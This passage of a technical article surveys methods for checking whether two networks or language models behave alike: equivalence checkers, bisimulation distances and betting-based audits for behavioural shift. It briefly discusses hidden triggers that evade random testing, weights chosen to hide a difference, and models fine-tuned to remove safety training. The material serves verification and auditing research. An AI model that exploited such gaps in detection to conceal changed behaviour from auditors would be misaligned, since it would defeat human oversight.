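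The puzzle also shows how long the shortest witness can be. If the program counts from zero to the largest number that fits in 2ⁿ bits, it needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) steps, and each step takes up a row of the grid. The shortest text that the transformer accepts is then at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens long, although the transformer's size is only polynomial in n. For n = 5 this is about 4.3 billion tokens, and for n = 10 it is about 10³⁰⁸. A finite witness distinguishes this transformer from one that rejects everything, but for n = 10 it is too long to write down or run through the transformer.

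Transformers can do this because they can reread the text, using it as external memory. If a finite automaton accepts any text at all, it accepts one no longer than its number of states, so an automaton for the same task would need at least 2^(2ⁿ) states. A recurrent network with fixed precision would need about 2ⁿ bits of hidden memory.

A deployed language model reads only a limited number of tokens, so differences beyond its limit don't matter, and the two models can be run on any witness within it. But a witness can still be long. With 16-bit column numbers, even a single row of the grid has 65,536 tiles of 18 symbols each, or about 1.2 million tokens.

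These proofs don't cover softmax attention with fixed precision, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave for future work the question of how compactly such transformers can describe texts. They cite a 2026 result by Marco Sälzer and colleagues that verification is undecidable for softmax transformers without position encodings if the precision is finite but unbounded.

Each of these proofs uses weights chosen to encode a program, a list of clauses or a counter. Training may rarely produce such weights, and some pairs of large models, such as a model before and after merging an adapter, are easy to compare. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode large counters, which might be easier to verify. But someone who wanted to hide a difference could choose the weights too, and even ordinary trained networks are hard to verify.

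### Asking a theorem prover

*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) expresses the comparison of two networks as a formula. The formula describes both networks running on the same input and requires their outputs to differ in some forbidden way, which can be any difference, a difference of at least ε, or a different top answer. Each ReLU unit becomes a choice between two cases. The theorem prover Z3, which TrainVerify also uses, looks for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds are a witness that the networks differ, and a proof that there are none shows that the networks are equivalent.

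One of their test tasks is V's rule, deciding whether ten bits contain three or more 1s in a row. They trained eight pairs of networks on it, with roughly 100 to 4,400 parameters per network. Z3 found a difference in the exact outputs of every pair in about a second or less. When only the top answer mattered, it found a difference in five pairs, the slowest after 450 seconds. It proved one pair, with about 450 parameters per network, equivalent in 182 seconds, and ran past the ten-minute limit on the two largest pairs. If the inputs can only be bits, running both networks on all 1,024 possible inputs would have been much faster.

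No such shortcut exists for images. On networks that classify handwritten digits from 784 pixels, with up to about 200,000 parameters, Z3 found a witness in 19 of 20 checks, always within two minutes. It proved equivalence easily only when the two networks were identical copies, with up to 5.6 million parameters in about 25 minutes. Eleftheriadis and colleagues then slightly changed one of a network's 7,960 parameters. Z3 could still prove in 30 seconds that the outputs stayed close, but it couldn't prove within ten minutes that the top answer never changed. When they changed two parameters, all these checks timed out.

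The same thing happened with a steering network for keeping a car in its lane. Z3 took about two seconds to find differences between versions saved after 30, 35 and 40 rounds of training. It could not prove in ten minutes that any two versions stayed within 0.5 of each other, on a scale from −1.04 to 1.04.

### Pushing whole regions through both networks

NNEquiv, a tool that Teuber and colleagues built in 2021, uses *geometric path enumeration*. It pushes a whole region of possible inputs through the first network, splitting the region in two wherever a ReLU unit is on for one part and off for the rest. It then pushes each piece through the second network and splits it further where necessary. On each final piece, both outputs are linear functions of the same inputs, so linear programming can find the largest difference between them. To save time, the tool first covers several pieces with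 one approximate shape and splits it only if the approximation is too loose.

NNEquiv was tested on nine pairs of networks, each consisting of an original and a retrained or distilled version. Four pairs came from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. These networks each have five inputs, 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. The other five pairs classify digits from 8-by-8-pixel images. NNEquiv proved that the outputs of the two networks in each aircraft pair stayed within 0.05 of each other. It proved that the networks in four of the digit pairs always gave the same top answer, and that the outputs of the fifth pair stayed within 15 of each other. The nine proofs took between 13 seconds and 12 minutes. An older tool based on integer programming was faster on four of the five digit pairs but exceeded a three-hour limit on three of the aircraft pairs.

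Each proof covers only a limited region of inputs, because larger regions need more splits. A difference outside the region would go unnoticed.

With a limit of two minutes per region, NNEquiv also found a witness in 890 of 900 regions known to contain one, while the best version of the older tool found one in 315. But each region was centred on an input where random sampling had already found a difference, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether either tool would find triggers like V's, which random sampling tends to miss.

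### Tracking the difference itself

*Differential verification* tracks the difference between two networks instead of following each one separately, which helps when their weights are similar. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and one network computes 2x while the other computes 2.01x. Their output ranges alone, −2 to 2 and −2.01 to 2.01, allow a difference of up to 4.01. Tracking the difference directly gives 0.01x, which is at most 0.01 in size. VeryDiff, a 2024 tool by Teuber and colleagues, updates bounds on the difference at every layer and splits the input region when the bounds are too loose.

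Tight bounds on the difference between two networks help prove that their outputs stay within ε, but not that the top answer stays the same. When the reference network's best two answers are almost tied, even a tiny difference can reverse them. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a notion of equivalence that requires the second network to give the same top answer only where the reference's confidence (its softmax probability for that answer) is at least δ.

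If the top answer has probability at least δ, every other answer has probability at most 1 − δ. The difference between two softmax input scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the top score must lead every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9, the lead is at least about 2.2. If the tool can prove that every score differs by less than half that, about 1.1, between the two networks, the top answer can't change.

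The next table compares VeryDiff with NNEquiv and a general-purpose verifier, α,β-CROWN. The second network in each pair was made by pruning the first (removing parts of it) and, in some cases, training the result further. The networks in the last row classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

| Test | VeryDiff | α,β-CROWN | NNEquiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, within ε: proofs | 150 | 121 | 37 |
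| Aircraft, within ε: differences found | 153 | 150 | 142 |
| Digits, within ε: proofs | 352 | 175 | 0 |
| Digits, within ε: differences found | 62 | 110 | 103 |
| Particle jets, same confident answer: proofs | 77 | 18 | not tested |

NNEquiv found nearly as many differences as the best tool on both sets but proved far fewer equivalences, and none on the digits. VeryDiff was also much faster than α,β-CROWN, with a median speedup of more than 300 times on the particle-jet problems that both solved. α,β-CROWN found more differences on the digits, probably because it first tries inputs designed to expose them.

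The confidence-based guarantee allows any behaviour on inputs where the reference network's confidence is below the threshold δ, so it is less useful when δ is high. For three of the particle-jet networks, both tools could prove it only for δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, and a reference network may almost never be that confident. The guarantee also relies on the reference's confidence being meaningful.

Differential verification works less well the more the two networks' weights differ. In the 2021 experiments, an earlier differential tool quickly verified aircraft networks whose weights had been rounded, which changed the weights by about 0.00009 on average. On retrained versions, where the average change was about 0.48, the tool timed out for small values of ε. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights by more than rounding does, and a distilled student may have no corresponding weights to compare.

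### The distance to a language model

The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 30 million times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers as input and the largest digit networks take 784, while a language model may read thousands of tokens, each represented by thousands of numbers. TrainVerify could handle a model of this size only because the two computations it compared came from the same design.

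Language models also contain operations, such as softmax attention in every layer, that tools for ReLU networks don't handle directly. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that verification has made substantial practical progress on feedforward networks, but that transformers remain largely out of reach.

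## What changes when behaviour is random?

Even if we had a tool that could verify language models, we would learn little from checking whether a fine-tuned model behaves exactly like the original. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which almost always alters some next-token probability, perhaps from 0.9 to 0.9001. An observer who can read exact probabilities will usually find a difference on the first prompt. The result is therefore "different" both for an update that corrects one date and for retraining that removes all of the model's refusals.

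Alessandro Giacalone, Chi-Chang Jou and Scott Smolka raised this problem for probabilistic systems in 1990, according to *Constructing Witnesses for Lower Bounds on Behavioural Distances* (Turkenburg, Beohar and colleagues, 2025). The useful question is how much two systems differ, and whether the difference exceeds a chosen tolerance ε. Total variation distance measures this difference only for a single history.

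### Labelled Markov chains

In a labelled Markov chain, each state has a label and a probability distribution over the next state. The observer sees the labels but not the states.

We earlier treated a language model as a Moore machine, with the sampler outside it. But someone who sees only text observes the model and sampler together, and for a fixed prompt these form a labelled Markov chain. The state is the text so far, the label is the newest token, and the transition probabilities are the next-token probabilities.

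A probabilistic bisimulation is an equivalence relation in which related states have the same label and the same total probability of moving into each group of related states. Suppose one state moves to each of two "ok" states with probability ¼ and to a "no" state with probability ½, while another moves to a single "ok" state or a "no" state with probability ½ each. If all these next states repeat their answers forever, the two starting states are bisimilar. Verification tools merge such states to make a model smaller before checking it.

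Bisimilar states give every sequence of labels the same probability, but *Minimising the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2024) explains that states with the same probabilities aren't always bisimilar. They are for a language model with an ordinary sampler, because the text reveals the state. The two notions can differ only when some of the randomness is hidden.

### Testing by restarting

An example from van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues (2005), in *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes*, shows what hidden randomness can do. We can present it as two chat services that receive a greeting and then a request:

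- Service X decides when the request arrives, and grants it with probability ½.
- Service Y tosses a hidden coin when the greeting arrives. After heads it will certainly grant the request, and after tails it will certainly refuse.

In ordinary runs, both services grant half of all requests. Suppose a tester can save a service's state after the greeting and make the request twice from that state. X grants both requests with probability ¼, and Y with probability ½.

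Kim Larsen and Arne Skou built a general theory of such tests in 1991. Their tester presses buttons on a black box. A button either goes down, in which case the box changes its state out of sight, or it stays up. The tester can also copy the box in its current state and experiment on each copy separately. In the simplified version by van Breugel and colleagues, a test has one of three forms:

- do nothing and succeed;
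- press a button and, if it goes down, continue with another test;
- make two copies of the current state, run a test on each, and succeed if both succeed.

Two states are bisimilar exactly when they pass every such test with the same probability. Larsen and Skou proved this for systems in which every transition probability is a multiple of some fixed number, using tests that also recorded failures. Van Breugel and colleagues showed that the result holds without restricting the probabilities or recording failures, even if the states form a continuum.

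A language model's state is easy to copy because it is the text. The tester sends the same text again and samples another token. Rare histories are also quick to reach. If a model writes a certain paragraph once in a million runs, the tester can type it in and sample what comes next instead of waiting for it to appear.

An agent that acts in the world is much harder to test this way, because nobody can return the world to the moment before it sent an email or sold shares. Unless the tester can run the agent in a simulation that saves its complete state, the tester has only ordinary runs, in which X and Y look identical. Resending a text can fail for a similar reason. If Y treats the repeated text as a new conversation, it tosses its coin again and gives the same results as X.

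### How long a separating word can be

A tester who can't copy states can still compare the probabilities of whole runs. The standard model is the probabilistic automaton, which reads a word one input at a time and picks each next state at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and input. It accepts the word if it ends in an accepting state. Two automata are equivalent if they accept every word with the same probability.

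Moore's bound for deterministic machines came from counting states. That argument doesn't carry over directly, because after reading a word a probabilistic automaton has a distribution over its states, and infinitely many distributions are possible. Doyen, Henzinger and Raskin, in *Equivalence of Labeled Markov Chains*, treat each distribution as a single state of a deterministic machine and prove that two automata are equivalent exactly when their starting distributions are bisimilar in that machine. Since the machine has infinitely many states, the search must be limited in some way other than counting them.

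*A Polynomial-time Algorithm for the Equivalence of Probabilistic Automata* (Tzeng, 1992) uses linear algebra to test whether two probabilistic automata are equivalent. *Learning Probabilistic Automata and Markov Chains via Queries* (Tzeng, 1992) summarises the method. Let n be the total number of states in the two automata.

1. For each word, write the probabilities of all the states of both automata as one list of n numbers.
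2. The difference between the two acceptance probabilities is a linear function of this list: add the entries for accepting states of one automaton and subtract those of the other.
3. Go through the words from shortest to longest. If a word's list is a linear combination of lists already kept, drop the word and all its continuations. Whatever happens after it is the same combination of what happens after the kept words, so it can't reveal anything new.
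4. At most n lists can be linearly independent, so the search keeps at most n words. If it keeps a word of length k, it has also kept all k shorter beginnings of that word, including the empty one. So k is at most n − 1.

If two probabilistic automata differ, they therefore differ on some word of at most n − 1 inputs. The entries for each automaton always add up to 1, so at most n − 1 lists can be independent. This lowers the bound to n − 2, the same as Moore's.

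R and V are probabilistic automata whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, with "ok" as acceptance. The search does not extend 0, 10 or 110, because each returns both machines to their starting states. It reaches 111 as its seventh word, whereas the plain search by length reaches it as its fifteenth. When the automata behave randomly, the search can skip more words. For example, it can skip the continuations of a word that leaves the automata in an even mixture of the state distributions produced by two other words.

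Randomness makes exact equivalence no harder to decide in principle, provided we have the full table of probabilities. *Language Equivalence for Probabilistic Automata*, by Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, gives a faster, randomised method. It turns each automaton into a polynomial with one term per word and compares the polynomials at random points, as in the Schwartz–Zippel test. One experiment compared two versions of a protocol in which processes arranged in a ring pass tokens until only one token is left. The versions announced each round at different points in the program, so they were equivalent but not bisimilar. Their automata had 612 and 613 states. The randomised method took about 4 seconds to compare them, and the corresponding deterministic method took 93.

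Kiefer and colleagues note that no program can always answer the slightly different question of whether one automaton accepts every word with at least the probability that another does. The bound on word length also doesn't show how large the difference is. Two automata may differ by one part in a billion on the separating word, and a tester with only samples would need an enormous number of runs to notice.

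### A distance between states

To define a distance that covers whole runs, we need couplings. A coupling runs two random systems side by side and allows their random choices to depend on each other, while each system keeps its usual probabilities. For example, the earlier policies P and Q answer "ok" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. We can couple them by drawing one number uniformly between 0 and 1. P answers "ok" if the number is below 0.9, and Q answers "ok" if it is below 0.6. Their answers then differ only when the number falls between 0.6 and 0.9, which has probability 0.3. No coupling can make this probability smaller, because 0.3 is the total variation distance between the policies' answer distributions.

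The behavioural distance d(x, y) between two states of a labelled Markov chain satisfies two conditions:

- If x and y have different labels, d(x, y) = 1.
- Otherwise, d(x, y) is the smallest expected distance between their next states that any coupling can achieve.

This definition is circular and can have several solutions. If two states have the same label and both stay where they are forever, the second condition only requires their distance to equal itself. We want the least solution, called the least fixed point, which gives 0 for this pair. We construct it by starting with distance 0 for every pair and applying the two conditions repeatedly. The first round raises the distance to 1 for pairs with different labels, and later rounds pass these differences back to earlier states. The distances never decrease between rounds, and they converge to the least fixed point. This is a numerical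 version of the construction for apartness.

*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) describes d(x, y) more directly as the smallest probability of ever seeing different labels, over all ways of coupling the two runs step by step. This minimum is 0 exactly when the states are bisimilar.

If the distance is 0.05, some coupling makes the two runs show identical labels forever with probability 0.95. The probability of any event that depends only on the labels, such as ever producing a certain word, therefore differs by at most 0.05 between the two systems.

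### Proving that two states are at least ε apart

Proving that a distance is large is awkward with couplings, because we would have to rule out all of the infinitely many possibilities. Turkenburg and colleagues instead use an equivalent definition based on scores. Each state gets a score from 0 to 1, and the scores of two states can't differ by more than their distance. For x and y with the same label, the distance is the largest difference in expected next score that such an assignment can achieve, so a single assignment is enough to prove a lower bound.

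We don't know the distances in advance, so we can't check directly whether an assignment is allowed. The solution is to prove smaller facts about the next states first. The system derives judgments of the form x #ε y, meaning that x and y are at least ε apart, from five rules:

- **Label rule:** states with different labels are at least 1 apart.
- **Expectation rule:** choose a score h(s) for each state s that x and y move to with different probabilities. Whenever h(s) > h(t), prove that s and t are at least h(s) − h(t) apart. Then x and y are at least ε apart for any ε up to Σ (τx(s) − τy(s)) · h(s), where τx(s) is the probability of moving from x to s.
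- **Zero rule:** any two states are at least 0 apart.
- **Symmetry rule:** if x and y are at least ε apart, so are y and x.
- **Weakening rule:** if two states are at least ε apart, they are also at least any smaller amount apart.

The main rule is the expectation rule. It requires scores only where the probabilities differ, so each use has finitely many premises as long as each state has finitely many possible next states, even if the chain as a whole is infinite.

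In a simple example from Turkenburg and colleagues, x and y have the same label. State x moves to x₁ or x₂ with probability ½ each, while y moves to y₁ with probability 2/5 and to y₂ with probability 3/5. We can let x₁ and y₁ answer "ok" forever and x₂ and y₂ answer "no" forever. The proof is short:

1. By the label rule, x₁ and y₁ are each at least 1 apart from both x₂ and y₂.
2. Give x₁ and y₁ a score of 1, and x₂ and y₂ a score of 0. The four facts in the previous line are all that the expectation rule needs.
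3. The expected next score is ½ from x and 2/5 from y, so x and y are at least 1/10 apart.

This bound is exact because a coupling can move to (x₁, y₁) with probability 2/5, to (x₂, y₂) with probability 1/2, and to the mismatched pair (x₁, y₂) with the remaining 1/10.

### A distance that no finite proof reaches

The next example is a random variant of R. Let y answer "ok" forever, as R does. Let x also answer "ok", but at each step it remains at x with probability ½ and otherwise moves to x₁, which answers "no" forever.

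The label rule shows that x₁ is at least 1 apart from both x and y. We can then use the expectation rule repeatedly, each time giving x a score equal to the bound we have just proved:

| Use of the rule | Score of x₁ | Score of x | Score of y | Bound proved for x and y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 7/8 |
| k | 1 | 1 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ | 0 | 1 − 1/2ᵏ |

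In the second row, for example, the expected next score is ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = ¾ from x and 0 from y.

The true distance is 1, because x eventually answers "no" with probability 1 and y never does. But no finite proof establishes that distance, because each use of the rule covers one more step, and after any fixed number of steps there is still some chance that x has answered only "ok".

Turkenburg and colleagues prove two theorems about what finite proofs can do in general. *Soundness* means that if there is a proof that x and y are at least ε apart, their distance is at least ε. They show this by induction on the proof. If the bounds for the next states are correct, the scores never differ by more than the true distances, so the scores are allowed and the expected difference is a lower bound on the distance between x and y.

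*Approximate completeness* means that for every margin δ > 0, some finite proof gives a bound within δ of the true distance. We can find one by following the construction of the distance from zero until it is close enough to the limit. In each round, linear programming finds the best scores. If the chain's probabilities are fractions, the scores are too, so they can be written exactly and used in the expectation rule.

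So whenever the distance between two states exceeds the tolerance, a finite proof can show it. For x and y with a tolerance of 0.99, seven uses of the expectation rule are enough, since 1 − 1/2⁷ ≈ 0.992. Two states are apart in the yes-or-no theory exactly when the rules prove a lower bound above zero on their distance.

Each proof can be converted into a formula that describes an observation. In Turkenburg and colleagues' logic, formulas have values from 0 to 1 instead of being true or false, and ○φ is the expected value of φ at the next state. In the example with distance 1/10, ○ok is ½ at x and 2/5 at y. These formulas are exponentially large in the worst case, but they are often smaller than those from an earlier construction by Amgad Rady and Franck van Breugel. For one chain, the number of recursive subformulas fell from 100 to 8.

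The method also works for some infinite chains that the earlier construction didn't cover. One example is a random walk on 0, 1, 2, … that goes up or down by one with equal probability, stops at 0, and shows a special label only there. A walk from 2 reaches 0 in two steps with probability ¼, but a walk from 3 can't get there that soon. Finite proofs that nest the expectation rule use this difference to show that the distance between 2 and 3 is at least ¼.

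### Proving that two states are at most ε apart

An upper bound is a claim about every later step, so it needs a coinductive proof. We propose a number c(s, t) for each pair of states and check that applying one more round of the construction to these numbers doesn't raise any of them. The rounds that build the true distance start from 0, which is no greater than any proposed number. Because each round is monotone, the values it produces also stay at or below the proposed numbers, and so does the true distance.

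Couplings make the check simple. Pairs with different labels must have c = 1. For every other pair, we give one coupling under which the expected value of c at the next pair is no larger than c at the current pair. We can then use these couplings at every step of a run of any length. One coupling per pair is enough because the distance is defined by the smallest expected value over all couplings, just as one assignment of scores was enough for a lower bound.

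Fatmi and colleagues give an example with two coins, which we toss until each lands on tails. Each coin is a system with two states, heads and tails, and tails is final. From heads, the fair coin lands on heads again with probability ½ and the biased coin with probability 3/8. Let f and g be the heads states of the fair and biased coins, and let t be the tails state. We couple the next tosses like this:

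| Next pair | Probability | Proposed distance c |
|---|---|---|
| both heads: (f, g) | 3/8 | 1/5 |
| fair heads, biased tails: (f, t) | 1/8 | 1 |
| both tails: (t, t) | 1/2 | 0 |

The fair coin lands on heads with probability 3/8 + 1/8 = ½ and the biased coin with probability 3/8, so this is a valid coupling. The expected value of c after one toss is

3/8 · 1/5 + 1/8 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/5.

This is no larger than the proposed distance for f and g, so the distance is at most 1/5. The proof covers runs of any length because whenever both coins land on heads, the run returns to the pair we have just checked. A looser proposal of 1/4 would also pass, since the expected value would be 7/32, which is below 1/4. A proposal of 1/10 would fail because the expected value would be 13/80, which is above 1/10.

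The expectation rule gives lower bounds that approach the same number, 1/5, without reaching it. Scoring tails as 1 and both heads states as 0 gives a lower bound of 5/8 − 1/2 = 1/8. Using that bound as the score of g raises the bound to 11/64, or about 0.172, and repeating this step gives about 0.189. The coinductive proof reaches 1/5 in one calculation.

A bisimulation is the special case in which the proposed distance is 0 for every related pair. Each coupling must then move only to related pairs, which is an equivalent definition of probabilistic bisimulation. The asymmetry between proving sameness and proving difference therefore remains when distances replace yes-or-no answers. A finite inductive proof can show that two states are more than ε apart whenever this is true, but showing that they are at most ε apart requires a distance bound that every step preserves.

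For a small chain, a program can find suitable couplings and compute the distance exactly. A language model has far too many states for that, so someone would have to define the couplings with a general rule and prove that the rule works for every text.

### When a tiny change makes the distance jump

In the random variant of R, an arbitrarily small change in one probability can move the distance between x and y from its lowest value, 0, to its highest, 1. If x moves to "no" with probability one in a million at each step instead of ½, the distance is still 1, because x will eventually answer "no". If the probability is exactly 0, the distance is 0.

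Fatmi and colleagues show that a fair coin and one with even a slight bias, each tossed forever, have a behavioural distance of 1, because their long-run frequencies of heads differ. A fine-tuned model that differs slightly from its original at every step of an endless text has the same problem, because the small differences add up. With no limit on length, behavioural distance can be as uninformative as exact equality.

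This matters especially when the probabilities are estimates. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a state s has distance 0.05 from both t and u. After a small change in the transition probabilities, the distance from s to t rises slightly, while the distance from s to u jumps to 1. Someone who had measured the probabilities with a small error might wrongly treat s and u as nearly interchangeable.

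Fatmi and colleagues prove that the distance between bisimilar states stays small under all sufficiently small changes exactly when some coupling brings the two runs into the same state with probability 1. This condition holds for two fair coins that are each tossed until they land tails, because both runs end in the same tails state. It fails for two separate fair coins tossed forever, because their runs never reach the same state. They also give a condition for states that aren't bisimilar, and a polynomial-time algorithm that checks both conditions.

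One remedy is to discount the future by multiplying the expected distance at the next step by a number γ below 1. *Probabilistic Bisimulation Metrics and Their Applications to Representation Learning* (Panangaden, 2023) describes such a distance for decision problems, where an agent chooses actions and receives rewards. For each action, the distance combines the difference in immediate reward with the discounted distance between next states, then takes the largest result over all actions. The distance between two states limits how much their best achievable discounted rewards can differ.

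Suppose x moves to "no" with probability 0.001 at each step and γ is 0.99. The discounted distance d between x and y satisfies d = 0.99 · (0.001 + 0.999 · d), so d is about 0.09 instead of 1.

Discounting also makes upper bounds easier to prove. Everything after the first k steps can add at most γᵏ to the distance, so with γ = 0.99, calculating the first 459 steps gives the distance to within 0.01. But late differences hardly count. A variant of R that behaves like R until it has seen a thousand 1s in a row, then answers "no" forever, would have a discounted distance of only about 0.00004 from R.

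## How much can be concluded from samples alone?

The finite proofs of difference in the previous section assume that the models' probabilities are known. A tester who sees only sampled text has to estimate them, and an unlucky sample can make two identical models look different. Evidence of difference based on samples therefore has an error rate, often set at 5%. The asymmetry between difference and sameness remains, because a tester can run a test that eventually stops and reports a difference if the models differ, and has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so if they don't.

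### Testing by betting

Ordinary significance tests don't work for a tester who keeps sampling until a difference appears. Their 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the tester runs the test once, on a sample size chosen in advance. Repeating the test after every observation makes a false alarm much more likely. *Who Drifted* (2026) repeated an ordinary test at every observation on streams of evaluation data in which nothing had changed. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

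Testing by betting avoids this problem. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new observation, at odds that would be fair if the models were the same. The tester's running total measures the evidence against sameness. Statisticians call this total an *e-process*. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) defines an e-process by the condition that, if the hypothesis under test is true, the expected total is at most 1 whenever the tester decides to stop. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the total ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α, by an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. With α = 0.05, the tester stops when the total reaches 20 units.

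The classic way to place such bets is to multiply likelihood ratios, a method that *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) traces to Abraham Wald's work of 1945. The earlier policies P and Q answer "ok" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. To test whether an unknown policy is P, with Q as the alternative, the tester multiplies the money by 0.6/0.9 after each "ok" and by 0.4/0.1 after each "no". If the policy is P, the expected multiplier is 0.9 · ⅔ + 0.1 · 4 = 1, so the bet is fair. If it is Q, the logarithm of the money rises by an average of KL(Q‖P) = 0.311 per answer, so the money reaches 20 after about ten answers.

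Usually the tester knows neither distribution. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test for this situation:

1. Send the same prompt to the reference model and the current model.
2. Score both answers from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. Call the scores b and b′.
3. Let a small neural network φ, trained only on earlier scores, turn each score into a number between −q and q, where q is less than ½.
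4. Multiply the money by the betting score, (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
5. Stop if the money has reached 1/α. Otherwise, add the new scores to the training data for φ and continue.

The test defines the distance between the models as the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) over all allowed networks φ. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the expected money can't grow. φ must be trained only on earlier scores, because a network that had already seen the new answers could increase the money by fitting their random noise.

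Suppose P is the reference, Q is the current model and ε is 0. Let φ give 0.4 for "ok" and −0.4 for "no". If both models give the same answer, the money stays the same. It grows to 1.8 times its current amount if only P answers "ok" (probability 0.36) and shrinks to 0.2 times that amount if only Q does (probability 0.06). The money's natural logarithm rises by about 0.115 per prompt on average, so the money reaches 20 after about 26 prompts. If both models behaved like P, the two kinds of mismatch would be equally likely and the money would tend to shrink.

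Richter and colleagues prove that the test stops with probability 1 if the distance exceeds ε, and with probability at most α if it doesn't. The first guarantee assumes that φ learns to bet well enough for the money to keep growing, which may be impossible if the distance is only a little above ε. In the example, with q = 0.4, the distance is 0.24. A tolerance of 0.1 raises the expected length of the test to about 200 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.2, dividing by e^ε lowers the logarithm of the money by 0.2 per prompt, while the best possible φ raises it by only about 0.12, so the money shrinks towards zero even though the distance exceeds the tolerance.

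### Detecting a change in toxicity

Richter and colleagues tried the test on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. They fine-tuned away each model's safety training and saved ten versions along the way. They compared each version with its original on prompts from a public collection that tends to provoke toxic text, and scored the answers with Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier. With α = 0.05 and 2,000 samples per run, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of 48 runs. Versions further from the original took fewer samples to detect. When they compared each original with itself, using different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

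To set a scale for the tolerance, they measured how far familiar changes moved Llama 3's toxicity scores. Changing the sampling settings moved them by a distance of 0.0038, and a version that another developer had trained to refuse less was 0.076 away. They then tested five versions of Llama 3 fine-tuned on ordinary tasks. At the lowest tolerances, the test detected all five in every run of 4,000 samples. Detection rates fell as the tolerance approached each version's estimated distance. One of these five, whose training tasks included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was the most toxic model overall, more toxic than the version trained to refuse less.

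The result covers only the behaviour that the scores measure. The test also pools scores from all prompts, so it can't detect that a model has become more toxic on one topic and less on another if the overall distribution stays the same. Richter and colleagues note that it isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors.

### What follows from finding no difference

A test that hasn't stopped doesn't show that two models are the same. The models might be identical, they might differ by less than the tolerance, or the tester might need more samples. About one in five runs on the least altered versions of Llama 3 ended without detecting the change.

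To get evidence from a negative result, the tester has to work out which differences the test would probably have found. Suppose each trial either shows a difference or doesn't, for example because both models always return their most probable answer. If the models differ on a proportion p of prompts, the probability that n independent trials show no difference is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

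p ≈ 3/n.

This is a 95% upper bound on the rate of differences. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such tests would find a difference.

After 10,000 trials without a difference, the bound is 0.0003. If people use the model a billion times, that bound allows up to 300,000 differences. Lowering that number to one would take three billion trials, three times the number of uses.

The bound also assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the trials. The version of V that waits for twenty 1s differs from R on about one in a million random words of twenty inputs, so 10,000 such trials would miss the difference 99% of the time. The bound of 0.0003 would be correct for random words but would not apply to a user who types only 1s.

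To confirm closeness, statisticians use *equivalence testing*, in which they assume that the difference is at least some tolerance, rather than zero, and gather evidence against that assumption. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* does this with e-processes, which let the tester check the evidence at any time. Samples can therefore confirm that a difference is below a positive tolerance, as long as the prompts come from a fixed distribution, but not that it is zero, because for any number of samples there is a difference too small for them to reveal.

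### Why closeness takes more samples

Even with a positive tolerance, certifying that two distributions are close can take far more samples than detecting that they differ. *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (2021) defines a *tolerant* tester as one that must accept any distribution within η of the reference and reject any distribution at least ε away, usually with probability at least ⅔. It may give either answer for distributions in between. A *non-tolerant* tester has η = 0, so it only has to accept distributions identical to the reference.

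Suppose a distribution has d possible outcomes and the tester knows the reference exactly. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, explain that non-tolerant testing, also called identity testing, takes on the order of √d/ε² samples. If η is half of ε, the number rises to the order of d/log d for a fixed ε. They prove that the general requirement, up to a logarithmic factor, is

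√d/ε² + (d/log d) · max{η/ε², (η/ε²)²}.

If the tester has only samples from both distributions, non-tolerant testing takes on the order of d^(2/3) samples for a fixed ε that isn't extremely small. The next table shows how these numbers grow for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, leaving out constant factors and the dependence on ε.

| Length of text | Outcomes d | Equal or far, known reference: √d | Equal or far, samples from both: d^(2/3) | Close or far: d/log d |
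|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 220 | 1,400 | 4,600 |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 50,000 | 1.8 million | 120 million |
| 10 tokens | 10⁴⁷ | 3 × 10²³ | 2 × 10³¹ | 9 × 10⁴⁴ |

The square root comes from repeated outcomes, as in the birthday problem. Suppose the reference gives equal probability to a million outcomes, while another distribution gives equal probability to only half of them, and the tester doesn't know which half. Until some outcome repeats, samples from the two look alike. A set of 10,000 samples contains about 50 matching pairs if it comes from the reference and about 100 if it comes from the other distribution, which is enough of a difference to tell them apart.

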